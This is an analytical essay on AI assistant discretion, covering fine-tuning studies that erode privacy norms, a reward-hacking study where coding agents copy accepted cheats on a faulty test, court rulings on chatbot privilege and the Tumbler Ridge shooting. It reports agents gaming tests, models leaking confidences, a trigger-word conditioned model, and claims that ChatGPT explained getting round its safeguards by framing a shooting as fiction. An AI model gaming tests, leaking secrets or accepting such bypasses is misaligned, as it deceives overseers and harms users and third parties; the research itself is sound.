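How much information to withhold from an assistant therefore depends on its task. An assistant that books restaurants doesn't need a passport number, so developers should withhold it rather than rely on training to keep the assistant from mentioning it. But an assistant that answers Ana's invitation to a ski weekend needs to be told that she is pregnant, if only so that it declines, and she has to depend on its judgement about whether to mention the pregnancy.

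## How training can weaken discretion by accident

Most companies that fine-tune a model do so for reasons other than discretion, such as getting it to handle customer complaints, sound kinder or do more without being told. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that such training can make a model much worse at judging what is private, while the usual tests show nothing wrong.

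### Helping without asking

Their main experiment used 3,000 invented requests to an office assistant, each with two replies that did the job equally well. In general, the assistant in the "forward" reply used emails, files and logs on its own initiative, and the one in the "cautious" reply asked first. In one example, a user asks about his last appointment. Both replies give the doctor's name and the date. The forward reply adds that he was discussing his back pain and offers some articles about it, while the cautious reply asks whether he wants help with anything else about the appointment.

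The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on the forward replies and another on the cautious ones. They then asked each model the PrivacyLens questions about whether an agent may include a secret in a message. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | Before | After forward replies | After cautious replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
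| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

Goel and colleagues report these results as relative changes:

relative change = (accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ accuracy before

For GPT-4o mini, this gives a fall of 98 per cent. The average fall after training on forward replies was 70.2 per cent. The paper puts the fall after cautious replies at under 1.5 per cent, but its own figures don't support this. The fall was 14 to 17 per cent for three of the six models, and about 7.5 per cent on average. That is still far smaller than the fall after forward replies, but the cautious replies seem to have done some harm too.

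Since the correct answer is always no, GPT-4o mini must have said yes to nearly every question. It wouldn't necessarily leak nearly everything, though, because models' answers to these questions were poor predictors of their leaks when PrivacyLens first appeared.

CIMemories, which has models write messages using a person's stored memories, is a better guide to how they behave, and it showed an average fall of only 15 per cent. In one case, a user named Sharon wants to ask her team leader for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 mentioned changes in her work schedule, while the copy trained on forward replies mentioned her "licensing situation", which hints that her professional licence has been suspended.

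The forward replies may also not have been as harmless as the paper suggests. Goel and colleagues argue that they contain no explicit privacy violations, because a personal assistant may use its user's files. But the prompt that produced them asked for a response that "crosses boundaries" and for a description of the norm it violated. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model learns from mild, well-meant intrusions. It doesn't show that harmless data weakens discretion, although a company that collects examples of a keen assistant could easily collect similar intrusions.

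### Sympathy, complaints and computer code

Goel and colleagues tested harmless data from existing collections by fine-tuning two of the models on 3,000 sympathetic conversations about emotional events, 3,000 customer support conversations from Twitter, or 3,000 school arithmetic problems. They also added irrelevant personal details to the sympathetic conversations, and trained on computer programs that printed or logged their internal variables. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the PrivacyLens questions.

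| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with the user's age, job and so on | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| The same, with finances as well | −28.5% | −24.2% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Programs that reveal their variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

The arithmetic problems made almost no difference (1.7 per cent), so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. The result for the programs is the strangest, because they contain no people or secrets. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model trained to display every variable starts to treat any information it can access as fit to share, but this is a guess that they didn't test directly.

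A company could easily release such a model without noticing the problem. After training on sympathetic or customer support conversations, the models' scores changed by at most 2 per cent on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious requests. Their scores on common-sense questions stayed the same or improved. The damage may not always be limited to discretion, though. Choudhari and Singh report in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* that training small customer support models on data containing personal details made them less safe as well as more likely to leak information.

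Goel and colleagues also estimated which examples did the most harm. In one of the most harmful, someone felt claustrophobic on a crowded train and the assistant replied that it liked its personal space too. A brief exchange about icons on a smartwatch did much less harm. When the most harmful tenth of the sympathetic conversations was removed, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 14.9 per cent instead of 24.3. The paper doesn't compare this with removing a random tenth, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

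Adding good examples helped only a little. GPT-4o mini's accuracy still fell by 65 per cent when cautious replies made up half of the office data. None of these experiments started with a model trained through reinforcement learning to write discreet messages, so it is unclear whether later training for another purpose would undo the benefits of that training.

### Where a model holds the norm

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called activations. Goel and colleagues examined the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on 50 of the PrivacyLens scenarios. At each layer, they converted the activations into the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there. In the original model, the early layers favoured neither answer, and the layers near the end favoured keeping the secret. After training on forward replies, most of the layers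 favoured neither answer, and the last ones leaned towards sharing it.

They also calculated a direction for privacy at each layer:

privacy direction = average activations for safe responses − average activations for leaky responses

Goel and colleagues compared the directions before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. For common-sense questions, the similarity stayed close to 1 throughout. For privacy, it dropped sharply from about layer 25 and reached −0.75 in the last layer. They concluded that fine-tuning had overwritten the privacy norm in the late layers and left general abilities intact.

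This goes slightly beyond the evidence. A model's last layers turn its earlier processing into an answer, so they will look different if the model now answers yes instead of no, even if its activations still mark the secret as private.

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, found that what a model says can differ from what it represents internally. They gave four small models 500 invented pairs of situations, such as a doctor discussing Alex's depression with a specialist or with friends at a dinner party. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from the models' activations alone which disclosures were acceptable. At the best layer, the probe separated these cases perfectly. On a separate set of cases, it scored up to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

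The same models still leaked private information. In one role-play, a friend has told Cameron in confidence about an eating disorder, and a colleague asks over lunch why the friend looks unwell. Llama 3.1 8B, playing characters like Cameron, leaked such information in 42.5 per cent of 200 scenarios. In another test, the four models leaked it in 24 to 39 per cent of 270 scenarios.

Three of Nissenbaum's parameters (the recipient, the type of information and the condition of transfer) appeared to occupy separate parts of the activations. On the second test, adjusting Llama 3.1's activations along all three at once reduced leaks from 24.1 to 2.6 per cent, while adjusting them along only one raised leaks above 50 per cent. This fits the theory that no single parameter determines whether a disclosure is appropriate. But the combined adjustment made the older Llama 2 leak more, and it can make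 a model's answers worse in general.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Wang and colleagues haven't shown that the norms influence what the models say. Their method could still help explain Goel and colleagues' results. Researchers could apply a probe to the same model before and after it trains on forward replies. If the probe still worked afterwards, the training would have weakened the link between the norm and the answer, and a little more training might repair it. If the probe failed, the model might have to learn the norm again.

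In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models to give forward replies when a request began with a trigger word and cautious replies otherwise. The models kept most secrets until the trigger word appeared, which suggests that the same weights can support both habits.

### Copying what gets accepted

An assistant can also pick up bad habits from other agents without any change to its weights. The best evidence concerns cheating on programming problems, not discretion. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the test and returning the answer it expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty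 test, or report the problem.

Only 7 per cent of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read their teammates' earlier programs, which the system had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

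Vaid tested how much acceptance mattered by changing the labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Acceptance therefore mattered, but most agents copied the cheat even without it, probably because the cheat showed them a method that worked. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if nobody had yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent for an accepted one.

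The habit didn't last long. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for other agents. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

Cheating that starts in training can spread in the same way. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents built on open models on programming tasks, and the agents learned to fool the automatic checks. Stronger commercial models then copied the cheating from these agents. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, so the ranking of models seems to depend on the setting.

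Leaking differs from these cheats because an agent can usually finish its task without it. Goel and colleagues put up to 256 examples of forward replies in the prompt, without changing the weights, and found no significant effect on the models' privacy scores, so seeing indiscreet help may not be enough to make a model indiscreet.

Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, measured leaks among 2,533 agents that posted on a simulated discussion site for 25 days. Each agent held an invented person's private details. Replies leaked some of these details 12.8 per cent of the time after a leaking reply and 1.6 per cent of the time after a clean one. The agents may have been copying each other, but the topic could explain much of the difference. The leakage rate was over 16 per cent in a forum for introductions and under 2 per cent in some technical forums, so a conversation that invites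 personal details could produce several leaks in a row without any agent influencing another.

### How far this resembles the hidden curriculum

As in medicine's hidden curriculum, the formal rule stays the same, but the learner picks up a different one from the conduct others accept. The models trained on forward replies learned from an assistant that used private files to help the files' owner, and they became more willing to pass on secrets to other people.

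The causes are less alike. Breed's reporters conformed partly out of respect, gratitude and ambition, but a model has no seniors to admire or career to protect. Fine-tuning simply makes the example replies more probable. The agents in Vaid's experiments had even less to gain, since nothing they did changed their weights. Learners can evidently copy accepted conduct without the motives Breed described, though those motives may still matter in people.

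The computer programs have no obvious human counterpart either. A junior doctor who learns to keep very detailed laboratory notes doesn't start gossiping about patients. Developers therefore can't predict what a model will learn from a set of examples by asking what a sensible trainee would conclude from them. They have to test the model before and after training. But unlike a medical school with its students, they can read everything in the training data, remove some of it and start again from the same model.

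### Whether newer models have the same weakness

GPT-4.1, the newest of the six models that Goel and colleagues fine-tuned, dates from April 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. Vaid tested much more recent models but did not train them.

Repeating the experiment with OpenAI's models is becoming harder. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new training in January 2027. Outside researchers can still fine-tune newer models with downloadable weights, and companies can run the experiment on their own models.

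Newer models may be better at combining helpfulness with discretion. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents and found that those that completed more tasks generally also read more data they didn't need and revealed more of it when questioned afterwards. GPT-5.1 was a partial exception. It completed about 86 per cent of its tasks, the second-highest share, but revealed such data only 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, which completed a similar share. An assistant can therefore be useful without revealing so much, but the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 would remain as discreet after a company fine-tuned it on customer complaints.

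## Whether an assistant can hold a professional's duties

To train an assistant to be discreet, developers need some idea of what discretion requires of it. Few settled norms exist for assistants, so developers could borrow a profession's. A chatbot that discusses a user's panic attacks would follow a therapist's rules, and one that reviews a lease would follow a lawyer's. Professionals also owe duties to particular people, who can sue them or complain to a regulator. In 2026, courts and governments in North America began to decide how much of this applies to an assistant and to the company behind it.

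### The norms of a role

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he feels lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests he look for help elsewhere. Whether this reply is appropriate depends on the chatbot's role. It would be a serious fault in a mental health app, but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser.

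Earp and colleagues sort what people expect of each other into four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. A patient expects care from a nurse, while a customer mainly expects a fair exchange from a shopkeeper. Discretion also depends on the relationship. An assistant helping someone drink less should probably mention last Saturday's bar bill, but one filing that person's expense claims should not, even though it has the same receipt.

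General principles settle few cases like this. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, point out that most AI guidelines list broad values such as fairness and well-being, whereas professions have spent decades arguing over their own hard cases. An assistant in a clinic would learn far more from the General Medical Council's guidance on patients who drive despite seizures than from an instruction to promote well-being.

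Professional and general ethics can also conflict. The lawyers who stayed silent while Alton Logan sat in prison followed their profession's rules, and most people would find the result appalling. Asscher and Musolesi describe a common view that general ethics should prevail, but they don't take sides. A developer has to choose which should prevail, because an assistant in the lawyers' position will either speak or stay silent.

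OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, mostly takes the general approach. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant was supposed to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online, and what counted as private depended partly on context. Those versions also ruled out whistleblowing and vigilantism as goals for the assistant. So if a user threatens someone, the company decides whether to call the police.

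### Who would owe the duty

An assistant can behave like a good doctor without owing anyone a duty. The law treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, people who must put a client's interests first, because clients have to reveal a great deal and can't easily check what happens to that information. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect personal data are in much the same position. He called them information fiduciaries and proposed that they should owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty, though these duties would be narrower than a doctor's.

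Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law whatever shareholders want, so a statute could settle the conflict. Directors would still be strongly tempted to put profit ahead of users, particularly at a company that sells advertising. A company funded by subscriptions has more reason to keep its users' trust.

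Balkin's proposal suits assistants because both the assistant and its provider receive whatever a user confides. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered", since the provider shapes what the assistant does. A therapist who promises confidentiality controls her own notes, but an assistant can't make that promise for its provider, whose staff may read the conversation. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about this and let outside contractors review chats without consent.

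### Many roles and two masters

A professional usually knows which role she is in. Ana's assistant helps with both her health and her letters to her manager, so it would have to follow a doctor's norms and then a secretary's. Asscher and Musolesi reply that people do this too. They imagine someone who practises both medicine and translation, and who follows medical ethics when working as a doctor and translators' ethics when translating.

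The comparison helps, but someone with two jobs normally has different clients for each and knows when one job ends. A user can ask an assistant about a rash and an insurance form in one sentence. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping separate memories for separate purposes, but the assistant would then sometimes lack information its user wants it to have.

Divided loyalty is the harder problem. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions of the business that deploys an assistant above those of the user, within limits the company sets. An insurer's assistant might therefore record a customer's account of an accident while following instructions that the customer can't see.

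Human professionals also have divided loyalties. An insurer chose the defence lawyer in *Spaulding*, and company doctors examine staff on an employer's behalf. The professions manage this partly by explaining the arrangement. Psychologists, for example, must explain the limits of confidentiality at the first meeting. An assistant could similarly tell the user at the start of a conversation who can read it and when the company might contact the police. Many people who would skip a long privacy policy would read two sentences.

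### Sanctions and repeated errors

A doctor who gossips about patients can lose her licence, but an assistant has no licence and faces no penalty in an ordinary conversation for revealing a confidence. Asscher and Musolesi warn against replacing professionals with AI, partly because people provide moral and legal accountability.

The lack of a licence doesn't settle the question, since journalists and household staff don't have one either. Employers, sources and courts penalise them instead, and a court can also make an AI company pay damages. But penalties on a company affect the assistant only if the company responds by retraining it or changing its instructions, and the company may do neither if the damages cost less than the changes would.

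A single model also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a trainee has a 2 per cent chance of misunderstanding a rule on confidentiality. Among 1,000 doctors who trained separately, about 20 will get it wrong, and a colleague may notice. If copies of one model replace all 1,000 doctors, the expected number is still 20, but there is a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 copies get it wrong and a 98 per cent chance that none do. Real models are less uniform, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Still, many share the tendency to disclose more as the stakes rise, so switching to a rival model may not help.

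The same uniformity makes errors easier to find and correct, because a developer can test a model on thousands of cases before release and change its behaviour everywhere with one update. A medical school cannot do this with its graduates. Scale is therefore a good argument for outside testing, but a weaker argument against giving assistants professional norms.

### Are conversations with an assistant privileged?

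Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, then shared them with the lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home that November seized about 31 of these documents.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, decided that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege protects communications between client and lawyer that are confidential and made for the purpose of legal advice. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that the documents failed on at least two of these points:

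- Claude isn't a lawyer. Rakoff quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that all recognised privileges require a trusting human relationship, such as one with "a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline."
- The conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on what users typed and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators.
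- Heppner acted on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Rakoff found this point closer. If the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

Heppner also lost protection for anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects preparations for a court case, but Rakoff limited it to material that lawyers prepare or request.

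A company could largely remove the second obstacle by promising not to train on conversations or disclose them voluntarily, but no contract can make Claude a licensed human. The lack of a licence may therefore determine whether a court protects what people tell an assistant, even though it matters only moderately for how the assistant should behave.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. They worry about people who could get legal help from AI tools. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association defends the decision, arguing that a chatbot is an interlocutor. The distinction has some force, because an email company carries a client's message to the lawyer and a translator puts it into another language, while Claude supplied its own ideas about the defence.

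Other courts have reached different results. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts *Heppner* with a Michigan civil case in which a man representing himself used ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists that ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, as one that protected work done with AI. The two decisions can be reconciled because the federal rules for civil cases protect documents that a party prepares for trial, and a person without a lawyer has to prepare their own. Gil (2026), writing in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court also protected a consultation with ChatGPT, in a commercial dispute.

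Paying for an AI service may not keep a business's legal questions privileged. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that Rakoff's reasoning applies to some corporate services that let staff ask legal questions, and suggests that lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters.

A ruling of 2 December 2026 concerns a court's confidentiality order, not privilege. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order*, describes how Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark, gave an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it, and that Tillman should first have certified the safeguards the order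 required.

In both *Heppner* and the Kansas case, the judges treated the assistant or its provider as what Nissenbaum would call a recipient of the user's information. A recipient with a professional's duties would have had to keep that information confidential, but neither judge found such a duty. Users are thus treated as having told someone, without the protection they would have if they had confided in a professional.

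### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with an AI deserve protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. The best reason is the usual one for privilege, that people who fear exposure will leave out the facts that matter. Those who can't afford a professional also have nowhere else to ask. The need is growing. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report on the rising number of Americans whose private chats have become public in court.

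Robbins's objection, that privilege belongs to trusting relationships between people, doesn't fully answer this. A lonely man may trust a chatbot more than he has ever trusted a lawyer. A stronger objection is that a broad privilege would hide evidence about the product. If an assistant gives someone dangerous advice, the conversation is the best record of it, and the assistant's maker would benefit from keeping that record secret.

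A narrower privilege could avoid much of this. It could cover people who are preparing to see a lawyer or representing themselves. Like attorney-client privilege, which belongs to the client, it could belong to the user alone and exclude requests for help with a future crime. Such a rule would probably have protected Heppner's reports, and it would give a company no right to keep its own failures secret.

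### The account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch people who return after a ban, and gave that account to the police.

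Press reports say the decision was contested. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) says about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson that campaigns for OpenAI to disclose more. The letter doesn't mention any disagreement. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

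Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence in California, over both what ChatGPT said to the Tumbler Ridge shooter and OpenAI's silence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises reports in the magazine *Mother Jones* that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made and explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction. If the reports are right, the comparison with a therapist who fails to pass on a threat is too favourable to OpenAI, because the therapist in *Tarasoff* hadn't helped his patient prepare.

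OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered all but those about weapons and explosives to be released on 8 December. OpenAI had cited privacy law in British Columbia, but the province opposed the sealing and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest. The company also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. The ruling doesn't settle that question for other cases, but if the act doesn't cover chatbots, their users lack a legal protection that email users have.

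Other facts remain in dispute. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

### A therapist's threshold and a company's

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for telling the police about a user, with advice from experts in mental health and policing. It no longer requires that the user has discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The table compares these criteria with the professional rules and with a Canadian bill that is not yet law.

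| Who decides | Danger required | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist in California | Serious danger of violence to another person | Must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim |
| Doctor in the UK | Silence may expose others to death or serious harm | May disclose |
| Lawyer under the US model rule | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm | May disclose |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Referral to police, under its own policy |
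| OpenAI, by February 2026 | The same, even if the user hasn't discussed target, means and timing | Referral to police, under its own policy |
| Chatbot company under Bill C-34 | User expresses an intention to harm themselves or others | Must refer to a suitable crisis service |

OpenAI's test requires the danger to be imminent, a condition that the American model rule for lawyers dropped two decades ago. The attack in Tumbler Ridge came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who applied the June test correctly might have stayed silent. The newer criteria are easier to meet but still refer to imminent risk.

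It is less clear that a therapist with the same information would have had to act. The Californian duty protects an intended victim, and the published accounts of the June conversations don't establish whether the user had named one. Therapists also have more choices, such as seeing a patient again next week, asking about weapons, talking to the family or arranging a hospital bed. OpenAI could ban the account, call the police or do both. The ban meant OpenAI could no longer monitor her through that account, but it made no one safer, and she opened another account.

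CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* points out that the police already knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only what she typed. That weakens the case for blaming the company alone, but it also shows why a referral might have mattered, since the police could have connected the threats to the guns.

CIGI's main worry is that a legal duty would encourage companies to report too much, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a service has 800 million users and one in a million is planning serious violence, which makes 800 people. Suppose too that automatic screening catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else. It would find 720 dangerous people and flag about 80,000 harmless ones:

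720 ÷ (720 + 80,000) ≈ 0.009

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. These numbers are invented, and human reviewers would remove many of the errors. But therapists never face the problem on this scale, because they assess only their own patients. Each mistaken flag may send armed officers to someone's door. Edelson quotes OpenAI's concern that unannounced visits could cause a young person "distress".

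Scanning also changes what confidentiality means. A therapist learns of a threat when her patient tells her, whereas an AI company finds one by searching everyone's conversations. Hospitals monitor staff to protect patients' secrets, but the company monitors the people confiding in its assistant. Users who notice the scanning may stop confiding, as psychiatrists warned patients would after *Tarasoff*, although the evidence that patients did so is weak.

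### What lawmakers have proposed

According to The Logic, the Canadian government asked an expert panel whether AI companies should have to tell the authorities about imminent violence. The law professor Emily Laidlaw told CKOM that a legal minimum probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* cautioned against starting with reporting, because this raises privacy problems and neglects how companies design chatbots.

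The resulting bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), covers chatbots that can simulate a sustained human relationship, including one that resembles "therapeutic support". According to the law firm Torys (2026), the harmful behaviours the bill targets include posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that a user could reasonably rely on. An assistant could still follow a therapist's norms, but it couldn't pretend to be a therapist.

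The bill also gives the company a duty similar to one that professionals have. An Epoch Times opinion piece, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, explains that a service would have to refer users who express an intention to kill themselves or harm anyone to appropriate crisis services. The writer objects that the bill doesn't define "appropriate", so these services might include the police. Referring the user to a helpline could be a useful option between banning them and sending the police, provided they agree to call.

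The bill's rules on telling the police mostly require disclosure. Companies would have to publish any procedure they have for reporting serious risks and disclose how often they use it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. A company has to disclose its criteria for telling the police only if it has any, according to the opinion piece, so a company with no procedure could apparently comply by saying so. Published figures would still let outsiders compare companies, which they can't do with most hospitals' disciplinary records.

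A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would supply some of the missing sanctions. DLA Piper (2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with criminal fines of up to 5 per cent for the worst offences. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 per cent would be $600 million. The regulator couldn't strike a model off, but retraining one could cost the company far less than a fine of that size.

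Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Geist, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), criticises it for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. In early December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). For now, each company's own policy largely determines whether it reports a threat like the one in June 2025.
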